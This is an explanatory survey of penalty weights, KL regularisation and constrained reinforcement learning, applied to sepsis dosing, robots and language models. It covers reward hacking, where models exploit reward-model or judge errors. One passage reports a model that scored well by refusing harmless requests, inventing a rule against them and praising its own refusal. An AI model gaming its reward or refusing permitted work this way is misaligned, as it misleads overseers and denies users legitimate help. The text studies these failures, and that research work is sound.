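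A uniform reference can make extreme actions more likely because it gives every action the same probability. With the five vasopressor levels in Jia and colleagues' sepsis study, it gives the top dose 20% of the time. Clinicians gave any vasopressor only 15% of the time and the top dose in a quarter of those cases, or about 4% of the time overall. If the learned reward correctly rated the top dose 2 points below every other level, an agent without regularisation would never give it.

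| Weight | Share of top doses, entropy regularisation | Share of top doses, KL penalty towards clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 14% | 2.5% |

Designers can remove this randomness after training by always taking the policy's most probable or average action, but the randomness is still dangerous while the agent is learning on a real patient or machine.

### A learner held close to a safe controller

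A fixed penalty treats all states alike, although an agent may know some of them well and others hardly at all. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, vary the strength of the penalty from state to state. Their reference is a controller that predicts the next several steps with an estimated model of the system and plans actions that stay within safety limits. A second agent learns by reinforcement, and the system carries out a mixture of the two actions:

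$$a=w(s)\,a_{\text{safe}}+(1-w(s))\,a_{\text{learner}}$$

On average, this is the action that minimises

$$(a-a_{\text{learner}})^2+\lambda\,(a-a_{\text{safe}})^2,\qquad \lambda=\frac{w}{1-w}$$

This is the same squared penalty on dose changes described in the second section, except that it measures the change from the safe controller's dose instead of the previous dose. An equal mixture corresponds to λ = 1, and a mixture with 99% of the safe action corresponds to λ = 99. The method is closely related to the KL penalty, because the KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same spread is proportional to the squared distance between their averages.

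The share w starts close to 1 everywhere. Training then adjusts it to maximise the critic's estimate of the mixed action's Q-value, so the learner gains influence where its actions appear better.

Tian and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems: a patient receiving insulin, a more complex patient receiving insulin and glucagon, a chemical reactor, and a cart that balances a pole. They counted how many of the first 100 training episodes broke a safety limit and averaged the count over five runs.

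| Method | Insulin | Insulin and glucagon | Reactor | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive mixture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe controller plus an unregularised learned correction | 7.8 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Learner alone (SAC) | 19.0 | 59.4 | 99.2 | 93.6 |

The third row is the most useful comparison because that method also starts from the safe controller. Its failures suggest that a good starting point is not enough if nothing limits the learned correction. After training, the adaptive mixture earned a higher return than the safe controller on all four systems, and its plotted trajectories oscillated less. The team did not report the size of the mixture's dose changes.

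In theory, the mixture eventually becomes the best possible policy, assuming that there is a single best policy and that the learner finds it. The weakness is that the critic both trains the learner and sets w, so if it overestimates the value of a dangerous action, it can also reduce the protection against that action. Tian and colleagues reply that rarely visited states have little influence on w, and they use the lower of two critics' estimates. Early in training on the reactor and the cart, the mixture's return fell below the safe controller's for a few episodes, though the mixture broke no limits.

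Safety also depends on how accurate the controller's model is. When the researchers changed two properties of the simulated insulin patient, failures appeared once both were at or below 37.5% of the values in the model. The controller caused all of these failures because it was planning for a patient who responded differently. Staying close to the controller was therefore dangerous until the learner had adapted enough to correct it.

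### KL-regularised sepsis dosing

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha (May 2026) applied a KL penalty to an agent that chooses among the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They selected a version with a penalty weight of 0.0005 and estimated its return in three ways.

| Off-policy estimate | Clinicians | Agent |
|---|---|---|
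| Weighted importance sampling | 8.60 | 9.18 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 17.76 | 18.42 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.50 | 17.80 |

The first method reweights recorded outcomes by how likely the agent was to choose the same treatments. The second learns the policy's Q-values from the records, and the third combines the two. All three give the agent a higher estimated value than the clinicians, but their estimates for the clinicians' own policy differ by a factor of two, far more than the reported gains of 2 to 7%.

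The headline results measure return, not jumps in dose or hazardous doses, so they do not show whether the penalty made treatment safer. The weight of 0.0005 also looks small. If it worked exactly as in the formula for the optimum, a Q-value advantage of 0.01 would multiply an action's odds by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. Its actual strength depends on how the penalty enters the training loss, but the weight alone is no evidence that the agent stays close to clinicians' choices.

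A policy that matches the reference exactly can still jump between doses. Suppose half of the clinicians keep a certain kind of patient on no vasopressor and the other half keep such patients on 0.27. If the state omits the previous dose, the reference policy is an even mixture of the two doses. An agent that draws a dose from this mixture every four hours has a KL divergence of zero from the reference, yet it changes the dose at half of all steps, which no clinician did.

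### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

Developers of language models use the KL penalty to stop a model from exploiting errors in its reward. In a common procedure, people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, while the KL penalty discourages it from departing from its starting version. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* for cases where the score rises while the true quality falls. The same problem occurs when a dosing agent finds a dose whose reward is higher than it should be.

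Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. They write the learned reward as true value plus error. The proof takes all outputs with a reward above some cut-off t and raises their combined probability to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly

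$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{reward}>t)}$$

where P is the probability under the reference. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises. The table shows this for c = 10.

| Cut-off t | New probability of exceeding it | KL if P = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if P = e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
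| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the average reward rises by 10 even though the policy has hardly changed. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the true value does not rise with the average.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues say that training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which could still improve the true value. They also prove that if errors and true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the expected true value without limit.

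Measurements suggest that errors in current reward models are light-tailed. Samples from two open reward models mostly appeared light-tailed, although one test with random text was ambiguous. A search for unusually high-scoring text also found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best result 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, at a divergence of 13 nats.

Independence is harder to defend, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which only mediocre outputs have errors, so the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. Selecting for a high score then gives an average true value of zero, no better than no selection. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

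A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed case, and sepsis agents usually have a bounded reward because survival is worth a fixed number of points. But in the example above, an error of only 10 points was enough to give the overrated dose a probability of 0.96, so a bounded reward offers no protection if β is small relative to the possible errors.

### References that imitate people

A hospital does not know exactly how likely its clinicians are to choose each dose, so it has to use a model fitted to their records as the reference. Cohen and colleagues argue that this makes the penalty unreliable. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful model gives some probability to actions the clinicians would never take, because the records do not rule them out. The agent can then raise that probability. Simple behaviour is especially hard to rule out, and policies that earn nearly the maximum reward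 can be simple to describe, such as "do whatever maximises the reward".

An agent can match a fitted model of clinicians' behaviour and still diverge greatly from the clinicians themselves. Suppose clinicians never give a certain dose, and the model gives it with probability 0.001 but otherwise matches them. An agent that copies the model exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the model, and the clinicians' divergence from the model is about 0.001 nats. But the agent's divergence from the clinicians is infinite, because it sometimes gives a dose they never give.

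Their main theorem is that once something happens that has never happened before, there is a policy with nearly the maximum reward whose KL divergence from the model is below a fixed bound. The bound depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes the event, the reward and the target reward level. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring.

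The theorem assumes an ideal predictor that considers every possible computer program, which no real system can do. Concluding that the policy is dangerous also requires assuming that nearly maximal reward is bad in reality and that the agent can find such a policy. Cohen and colleagues defend the idealisation by arguing that a problem for perfectly careful reasoning should worry designers whose systems are becoming more careful.

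Part of the argument was tested with the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher, and its reward was how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. A hard limit held the KL divergence over the whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats. The agents learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. They used most of the permitted divergence on the first few silences, after which the reference model also predicted more silence. An automated judge preferred the reference model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

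An allowance of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the reference does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human teachers would respond to a student with repeated silence, so the agent's behaviour probably differed more from that of people than from that of the reference model. The experiment did not test whether reward-maximising policies are simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

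As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. If three plausible models give an extreme dose probabilities of 0.002, 0.001 and 0, the pessimistic reference gives it 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, an agent that stays close to this reference is guaranteed to be at least as close to the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute the reference for a large model, and Cohen and colleagues did not test it. A dosing agent could approximate it with several models fitted to the same records, but those models may all be wrong about the same cases.

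### Two experiments on the penalty's weight

Raising the KL weight does not always prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on scores from a judge, a second model that rated each answer from 0 to 9. They tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Every version learned to exploit the judge, and independent ratings from a much larger model showed a similar pattern of reward hacking at every weight.

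A large enough weight must prevent reward hacking, because it prevents all change. In the sweep, none of the five weights was large enough for the one model and one judge tested. By the formula for the optimum, at a weight of 0.1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by 22,000. This estimate is rough, because the training method rescales rewards and may stop before reaching the optimum, but even the highest weight was probably weak. The independent ratings are also fallible. In another experiment in the same paper, a model earned high ratings from the larger model by refusing harmless requests, inventing a rule that forbade them and praising its own refusal.

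Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) show in *Wrong the Same Way* that a strong penalty can preserve errors that training would otherwise remove. They trained a tiny language model on single-digit multiplication, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each question. At the KL optimum, two answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy, so the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong stays the same for any value of β.

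In one setting, each question had its own accepted wrong answer. Training without a KL penalty nearly eliminated these answers, because each was penalised on all the other questions. Accuracy reached 97.8%. With a KL weight of 0.3, the wrong answers kept their original share and accuracy reached only 82.1%. In the opposite setting, all questions accepted the same wrong answer. At one learning rate, training without a KL penalty raised that answer's average share of accepted answers by 60 percentage points, so staying close to the reference would have been better.

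Li and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps only when the reference's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the mix that training would reach. The model had only about 100,000 parameters, the researchers planted the errors, and the direction of change depended on the learning rate. But the result about equal rewards is mathematical and applies to any policy that reaches the KL optimum.

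### Moving the reference, or doing without one

A fixed reference holds the policy back once the policy has improved on it. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) address this for image-generation models by applying the KL penalty only to the 10% or so of images whose rewards look least trustworthy. These are the images that the main reward model ranks furthest above the rankings from two other reward models. They also replace the reference from time to time with a recent copy of the policy. In their experiments, this reduced reward hacking without slowing learning.

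Replacing the reference policy after each round of training removes the limit on total change. In the example of the overrated dose, one round at β = 5 raises the dose's probability from 0.001 to 0.007. If the designer makes the resulting policy the new reference and trains again, the probability rises to 0.05. Two more rounds raise it to 0.29 and then 0.75. Four rounds at β = 5 have the same effect as one round at β = 1.25. Applying the penalty selectively helps only if the other reward models do not share the error.

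*Gradient regularisation* does not require a reference policy. It penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, which steers training towards policies whose reward hardly changes when the parameters change slightly. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the learned reward is more accurate for these policies. If true quality changes only gradually between similar actions, a learned reward with a sharp peak must be wrong somewhere near that peak.

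Their proof assumes continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution, a smooth learned reward and a true reward that cannot change abruptly. These assumptions fit a continuous drug dose better than text. In the experiments, gradient regularisation did better than a KL penalty with learned reward models, rule-based rewards for mathematics and language-model judges. Periodically replacing the KL reference also led to flatter regions and more accurate rewards, which may partly explain why moving the reference can work. But Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not show that the method avoids regions where the reward is flat and wrong, such as a reward that consistently overrates all high doses.

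Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, tested gradient regularisation on a small problem in which a checker accepted some wrong responses, and found that the probability of those responses still rose. They also proved that no method using only the policy and the checker can guarantee to make accepted wrong responses less likely without ever making accepted right ones less likely. If the checker accepts one group of right responses and one group of wrong ones, swapping which group is right would not change anything observed during training.

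The proof concerns only guarantees that hold for every possible labelling, so it does not rule out methods that usually help. A designer can also add information. Assuming that true quality changes smoothly excludes some labellings, and a reference policy based on expert practice is informative to the extent that the experts are right. Moya and colleagues add information by auditing some of the accepted responses. In a language-model test, ordinary training produced responses that the checker accepted 99.4% of the time, but only 2.2% were correct. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct.

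### Limited change and correct change

Penalising departure from a reference policy limits how much a policy changes, but does not make the change correct. In the study by Festor and colleagues, clinicians left dangerously low blood pressure untreated 54% of the time. Suppose that treatment was always the better choice. If the learned reward rates the two options equally, an agent at the KL optimum also leaves 54% of these patients untreated, whatever the weight β. If the reward correctly favours treatment by 1 point, the agent leaves 30% untreated at β = 1 and 49% at β = 5. The same increase in β cut the probability of the overrated extreme dose from 0.96 to 0.007. Before choosing a high weight, a designer therefore needs evidence that the reference treats the patients in question well.

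## Choosing the weight, or replacing it with a constraint

A fixed weight λ sets how much extra return justifies one more unit of *cost*, meaning whatever the penalty measures, such as the number of large dose jumps per hundred patients. At λ = 10, the agent accepts another unit of cost whenever it brings more than 10 points of return. A constraint instead sets a limit d on the expected cost C. Jia and colleagues' safety requirement, that sudden changes should be close to clinician practice, is closer to a limit than to a weight. Clinicians made the largest jump in 2.6% of test patients, but a designer cannot work out what weight to use from that figure.

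### Why the exchange rate is hard to guess

The right weight depends on the scale of the reward. When survival is worth 100 points more than death, a penalty of 8 points for a jump in dose is equivalent, as before, to lowering the probability of survival by 8 percentage points. In the reward used by Raghu and colleagues, survival earns 15 points and death −15, a difference of 30, so the same penalty is equivalent to about 27 percentage points. Copying the weight from the first agent to the second therefore more than triples the penalty relative to the value of survival.

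The right weight also depends on the units of the penalised quantity. Recording norepinephrine in nanograms instead of micrograms multiplies the recorded value of every dose change by 1,000. To have the same effect, an absolute penalty needs a thousandth of the weight, and a squared penalty needs a millionth.

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, train an agent to explore a small grid as evenly as it can within a safety limit, and penalise the square of any excess over that limit. Suppose the limit applies to the cost of falling into holes, and a designer halves both the cost per hole and the limit. The holes are as undesirable as before, but the penalty for the same behaviour falls to a quarter, so the weight must be four times as large to compensate.

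### A policy that no weight selects

Some policies cannot be obtained with any weight. Suppose an agent can learn only three policies, and the cost limit is 5.

| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at λ = 0.3 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 10 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The middle policy is the best single policy within the limit. It beats the cautious one only if λ is below 0.4, and the bold one only if λ is above 0.8, so no weight puts it first. On a graph of return against cost, the straight line from the cautious policy to the bold one passes through a return of 7 at a cost of 5. The middle policy lies below that line, and a fixed weight never selects a policy below the line.

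Choosing between the bold and the cautious policy by coin toss for each patient gives an average return of 7 and an average cost of 5. This beats the middle policy and meets the limit, but only on average, because half of the patients get a policy with twice the permitted cost. Meeting a limit on average may be fine for an electricity budget, but it is much harder to defend for dangerous changes in dose.

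### Searching by hand

The usual way to choose the weight λ is to train an agent at each of several values, measure return and cost separately on validation data, and keep the agent with the highest return among those with an acceptable cost. The comparison should use the unpenalised return, since the penalised return changes with λ. Festor and colleagues found their 30-point penalty by this kind of trial and error.

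*TherapyGym* (2026), a paper on training therapy chatbots, tested safety weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. With no penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 0.13 to 0.43. Weights of 0.2 and 1 often drove the total reward below zero early in training and made learning unstable. The researchers chose 0.1, which kept violations low and preserved the gains in therapeutic skill. Doubling that weight often caused problems, so a coarser search could easily have missed 0.1.

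Searching for weights takes many more training runs when there are several penalties. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, mention a walking robot whose reward had as many as 16 terms with 11 distinct weights. Trying every combination of five values for each of three penalties takes 125 training runs, not counting repeats to allow for random starts.

### Penalising only the excess over a limit

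A designer who knows the limit d can penalise only the excess, g = C − d, where C is the policy's average cost. An *exact penalty* subtracts λ max(0, g) from the return, and a *quadratic penalty* subtracts λ max(0, g)². The threshold penalty in the sepsis study has the same shape as an exact penalty, but it applies to each change in dose rather than to the policy's average cost.

The exact and quadratic penalties can both select the middle policy in the example above, as long as the agent must commit to a single policy. The middle and cautious policies incur no penalty, so they score 6 and 4. The bold policy scores 10 − 5λ under the exact penalty and 10 − 25λ under the quadratic one, so the middle policy scores highest once λ exceeds 0.8 or 0.16 respectively.

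Exact and quadratic penalties need very different weights when the agent can adjust its cost continuously. Suppose that near the limit each extra unit of cost brings 2 points of return. With an exact penalty, the agent stops at the limit if the weight is above 2 and exceeds it if the weight is below 2. With a quadratic penalty, the agent maximises 2g − λg², where g is the excess over the limit, so it exceeds the limit by 1/λ. The excess is 1 at λ = 1, 0.1 at λ = 10 and 0.01 at λ = 100, and it never reaches zero. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, the weight is likewise proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted excess.

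The minimum weight for an exact penalty is the exchange rate at the limit, which the designer does not know. The designer could set the weight very high, but Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) point out in *CSPO* that large weights amplify the noise in the estimated gradient and can make the policy too cautious.

Penalising only the predicted cost that exceeds the remaining budget can also preserve return. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this with penalising all predicted cost, as ways of making costly actions less likely on a simulated task. With a weight of 1 for both, penalising only the excess gave a higher return (0.769 against 0.633) and a slightly lower cost (1.750 against 1.833). It also did better on both measures at weights of 0.1 and 0.5.

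### A weight that training adjusts

A *Lagrange multiplier* is a penalty weight that training adjusts until the policy meets the constraint. Training alternates between two steps. First the agent improves its policy under the current weight, and then the weight changes according to the measured cost:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big)$$

With a limit of 25, a measured cost of 60 and a step size η of 0.01, the weight rises by 0.35 per update. If the cost later falls to 15, the weight drops by 0.10 per update. Unlike the rising weight in CATS, which follows a fixed schedule, a multiplier changes with the policy's measured cost.

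The weight keeps rising while the policy is still responding. Suppose that under a constant weight λ the cost would eventually settle at 60 − 35λ, so that the correct weight is 1. Suppose also that the cost moves only a fifth of the way to that level after each update. The second and third columns below follow from the rule above.

| Update | Multiplier: weight | Multiplier: cost | With correction: weight | With correction: cost |
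|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.0 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 57.6 | 1.40 | 50.2 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 42.0 | 1.26 | 32.8 |
| 8 | 1.53 | 21.9 | 1.10 | 25.3 |
| 12 | 1.28 | 16.0 | 1.03 | 24.2 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 20.3 | 1.00 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 25.6 | 1.00 | 24.8 |

The plain multiplier is too low for the first three updates, while the cost is far above the limit. It then overshoots to 1.53, which pushes the cost down to 16 and loses return unnecessarily. By update 20 the multiplier has fallen too far, and the cost is over the limit again.

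The last two columns show the effect of adding a correction from control engineering. A *PID controller* combines the current error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and the error's rate of change (derivative). The ordinary multiplier uses only the accumulated error. Here the weight also includes 0.03 times the current excess, which responds immediately and fades as the cost approaches the limit. The cost still takes about nine updates to come within the limit, but the total excess before then is 40% smaller, and the cost then stays between 24 and 25. A derivative term would also raise the weight whenever the cost was climbing. The drawback is that the designer has up to three settings to tune instead of one.

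Small updates make the multiplier lag, but larger ones do not solve the problem. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers what happens if training finds the best multiplier for the current policy at each update. The multiplier is then zero if the cost is below the limit and the maximum allowed value if it is above, so it switches abruptly even when the cost estimate is perfect.

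In the three-policy example, a multiplier never settles. When the weight is below 0.6, the agent prefers the bold policy, whose cost of 10 makes the weight rise. When it is above 0.6, the agent prefers the cautious policy, whose cost of 0 makes the weight fall. The average over training approaches a return of 7 and a cost of 5, but a designer who stops training at any moment gets either the bold policy or the cautious one.

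### Penalties that start before the limit is reached

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, start the penalty while the policy is still within the limit. Their barrier function is

$$\varphi(g)=\begin{cases}-\frac1\tau\log(-g) & \text{if } g\le-\frac{1}{\tau^2}\\[2pt] \tau g-\frac1\tau\log\frac{1}{\tau^2}+\frac1\tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

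where τ is a constant. The slope of φ acts as the penalty weight. With τ = 2, the weight is 0.125 when the cost is 4 units below the limit, 0.5 at 1 unit below and 2 at a quarter of a unit below. From there on it stays at 2, so past the limit the barrier is just an exact penalty with weight τ. If an extra unit of cost brings more than τ points of return, the agent can still gain by exceeding the limit.

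Yang and colleagues object that the multiplier imposes no penalty until a violation occurs. That is true at the start of training, but later, a multiplier that has risen stays above zero for some time after the cost falls. In the table above, the weight is still 1.28 at a cost of 16.

Tests of the method used four simulated robots with speed limits, with six training runs for each. The cost limit was half the cost that an unconstrained agent incurred.

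| Robot (cost limit) | Multiplier: return | Multiplier: cost | Preemptive: return | Preemptive: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,307 | 260 ± 40 | 1,342 | 240 ± 3 |
| Walker (333) | 2,786 | 296 ± 61 | 3,573 | 313 ± 18 |
| Ant (465) | 3,444 | 467 ± 110 | 3,752 | 448 ± 9 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3,303 | 515 ± 294 | 3,747 | 432 ± 16 |

The preemptive penalty kept the average cost below the limit on all four tasks and had the highest return of the five methods compared. Its results also varied less between training runs, which matters at least as much, because a HalfCheetah cost of 515 ± 294 makes the next run's cost hard to predict. However, the method also includes an extra reward for exploring safely near the limit, so the barrier may not be the only cause of these results.

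Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong also act early, but they reduce the weight on the task as well. Their method, ROGER, divides each penalty by its limit, squares the results and adds them up, capping the total at 1. This total is the combined weight of the penalties, and the task reward gets the remaining weight. If a robot's only penalty is for tilting and it has reached half the permitted tilt, the weights are 0.25 for the penalty and 0.75 for the task. At the limit, the task reward has no weight. ROGER uses a cautious estimate of the tilt that allows for three standard deviations of random variation.

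### How the methods compare after training

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested eight algorithms on industrial planning problems such as scheduling power stations, managing stock and blending fuels. The main comparison covers eight environments, each with a cost limit of 25. Conventional optimisation software supplied the best achievable reward for reference.

| Algorithm | How it handles the limit | Environments within the limit |
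|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | Multiplier | 5 |
| CPO | Constraint in every policy update | 4 |
| FOCOPS | Constrained update, then projection | 3 |
| OnCRPO | Works only on cost while over the limit | 3 |
| P3O | Exact penalty | 3 |
| SAC-Lag | Multiplier | 2 |
| SAC-PID | Multiplier with PID correction | 1 |
| DDPG-Lag | Multiplier | 1 |

Meeting the limit was easier than also earning a good reward. TRPO-Lag came within 35% of the best achievable reward while respecting the limit in three environments, whereas P3O, SAC-PID and DDPG-Lag did so in none. No algorithm did so on the blending problem or on two chemical-plant scheduling problems, where a small change in an action can make a plan infeasible.

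Three of the algorithms use a plain multiplier, but they met the limit in five, two and one environments. How an algorithm updates its policy therefore seems to matter at least as much as how it sets the weight. TRPO-Lag makes small updates from fresh data, while SAC-Lag and DDPG-Lag reuse old data. Ramanujam and colleagues suspect that this reuse makes the two algorithms' cost estimates less reliable. A sepsis agent that learns from records may have the same problem, since it has only old data.

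The comparison by Belouadah and colleagues holds more of the training set-up constant. It covers nine simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs. Their own method, CSPO, keeps the multiplier and adds a temporary extra weight whenever the policy exceeds the limit:

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,g)}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^2}$$

The gradient ∇g measures how strongly the cost responds to the policy's parameters. When the cost is very sensitive to them, the extra weight is small, which reduces overshoot. α controls how quickly the policy should return to the limit.

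Over the last 100 rounds of training, CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks. The plain multiplier (PPO-Lag) and a multiplier with PID correction each exceeded it on four, though several of these excesses were under 1 unit. On one navigation task, PointGoal, the returns were 23.8 for CSPO, 21.8 for the plain multiplier and 6.4 for the PID version. On HalfCheetah, however, CSPO's return was 2,008, against 2,798 for the PID version, which also stayed within the limit. Belouadah and colleagues chose α separately for the navigation and locomotion tasks, so some of CSPO's advantage may come from tuning.

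### Violations during training

A policy that ends within the limit may have exceeded it hundreds of times during training. These violations are harmless in a simulator but can break a real robot. Belouadah and colleagues counted the violations and measured how many training rounds a policy took to get back within the limit.

| Task | Measure | Multiplier | With PID correction | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
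| PointGoal | Rounds to recover | 7.1 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| PointGoal | Violations | 112 | 144 | 66 |
| Ant | Rounds to recover | 14.0 | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| Ant | Violations | 122 | 135 | 123 |
| Humanoid | Rounds to recover | 9.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Humanoid | Violations | 140 | 124 | 101 |

The PID correction shortened recovery on seven of the nine tasks but increased the number of violations on seven. It seems to have replaced a few long periods above the limit with many short ones. CSPO recovered faster than the plain multiplier on every task and had fewer violations on seven. Most CSPO runs still broke the limit dozens of times, so none of these three methods is suitable for learning directly on a patient.

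Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a simulated 60-kilogram four-legged robot to walk forward without tilting more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees). They tuned each method's settings and ran at least ten repetitions of 500 episodes.

| Method | Violations during training | Final speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Estimated probability 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Fixed barrier penalties | Estimated probability 0.16 to 0.60 | |
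| Multiplier | Estimated probability 0.02 | |
| Fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 steps | 0.3 |
| CRPO (only reduces cost while over the limit) | 0 in 25,000 steps | 0.3 |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 |

The well-tuned fixed penalty had far fewer violations than the multiplier, whose weight started low and was learned through violations. But the fixed weight applied even when the robot was steady, which may be why the robot ended up walking at half the speed it reached with ROGER. The poor result for fixed barriers also shows that starting a penalty early is not enough on its own.

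A real robot of the same weight then learned to walk with ROGER in five trials of almost an hour each. It never fell, stayed within the tilt limit and reached 0.3 metres per second. The team did not train the real robot with the other methods. ROGER relies on the system changing gently and on the best behaviour incurring penalties close to zero. It could not rule out falls on a simulated hopping robot, which is far less stable.

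### The dispute over fixed penalties

*Position* (2025) calls on deep-learning researchers to replace fixed penalties with constraints. The case for this is strong when the penalty applies to all cost. A hospital can debate whether 3% of patients may have a large jump in dose, but it has no natural way to debate whether λ should be 0.1 or 0.2. Rescaling the reward also changes the right weight but not the meaning of the limit. Some acceptable policies, like the middle one in the example, are not optimal at any weight.

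The defenders of fixed penalties accept most of this. They also state a limit, but they penalise the excess with a large constant weight instead of adjusting a multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, make the argument for language models, where the cost is a harmfulness score. Compare the policy that is best under an exact penalty with the best policy within the limit. The first must score at least as well as the second, which incurs no penalty. Its own penalty therefore cannot exceed its advantage in return. If rewards lie between 0 and R, that advantage is at most R, so

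$$\lambda\times\text{excess}\le R\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{excess}\le\varepsilon\ \text{ if }\ \lambda\ge\frac{R}{\varepsilon}$$

With rewards from 0 to 10 and a permitted excess of 0.1, a weight of 100 is enough. If rewards can also be as low as −R, the same reasoning requires twice the weight. The guarantee applies to the average harmfulness score and holds only if training finds the best policy. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight in practice and do not calculate R, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to their trained models.

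Their second argument is that guarantees for multipliers often apply to an average over all the policies seen in training. Nobody can deploy that average, because averaging the parameters of neural networks does not average their behaviour. To measure how much this matters, Wolf and colleagues compared a fixed quadratic penalty with a tuned multiplier method, checking every policy saved late in training. The second task was to swing up a pole on a cart without moving the cart too far.

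| | Fixed penalty | Tuned multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Grid: policies at most 0.1 over the limit | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Cart: policies at most 0.1 over the limit | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Cart: pole up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

The comparison involved only one multiplier method, and the agents' goal was to explore as widely as possible rather than to earn an ordinary task reward. When training oscillates, a designer can also choose a saved policy that meets the limit and confirm this on fresh data. Still, that choice matters much less with a method that produces an acceptable policy 97% of the time.

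Wolf and colleagues also found that overestimating the weight was fairly harmless. Once it was large enough to enforce the limit on the grid, increasing it further mainly slowed learning. Increasing the weight 20,000-fold, from 0.005 to 100, made training less than five times as long, from about 2,200 rounds to 10,000. In contrast, Belouadah and colleagues found that a plain multiplier was sensitive to its starting value and step size. A constraint therefore still needs tuning, but this tuning affects how training reaches the limit rather than the limit itself.

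Increasing the weight doesn't help if the training algorithm cancels out the increase. *TAP* (2026) describes this problem with GRPO, a method for training language models. GRPO generates a group of attempts at the same task and standardises their rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose three attempts earn 1 point and a fourth causes harm and gets −P. After standardisation, the rewards are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73 whatever the size of P. In the paper's experiments, most risky episodes still ended in a violation after the negative rewards were multiplied by 4 or 8, and the agent still rarely checked before acting.

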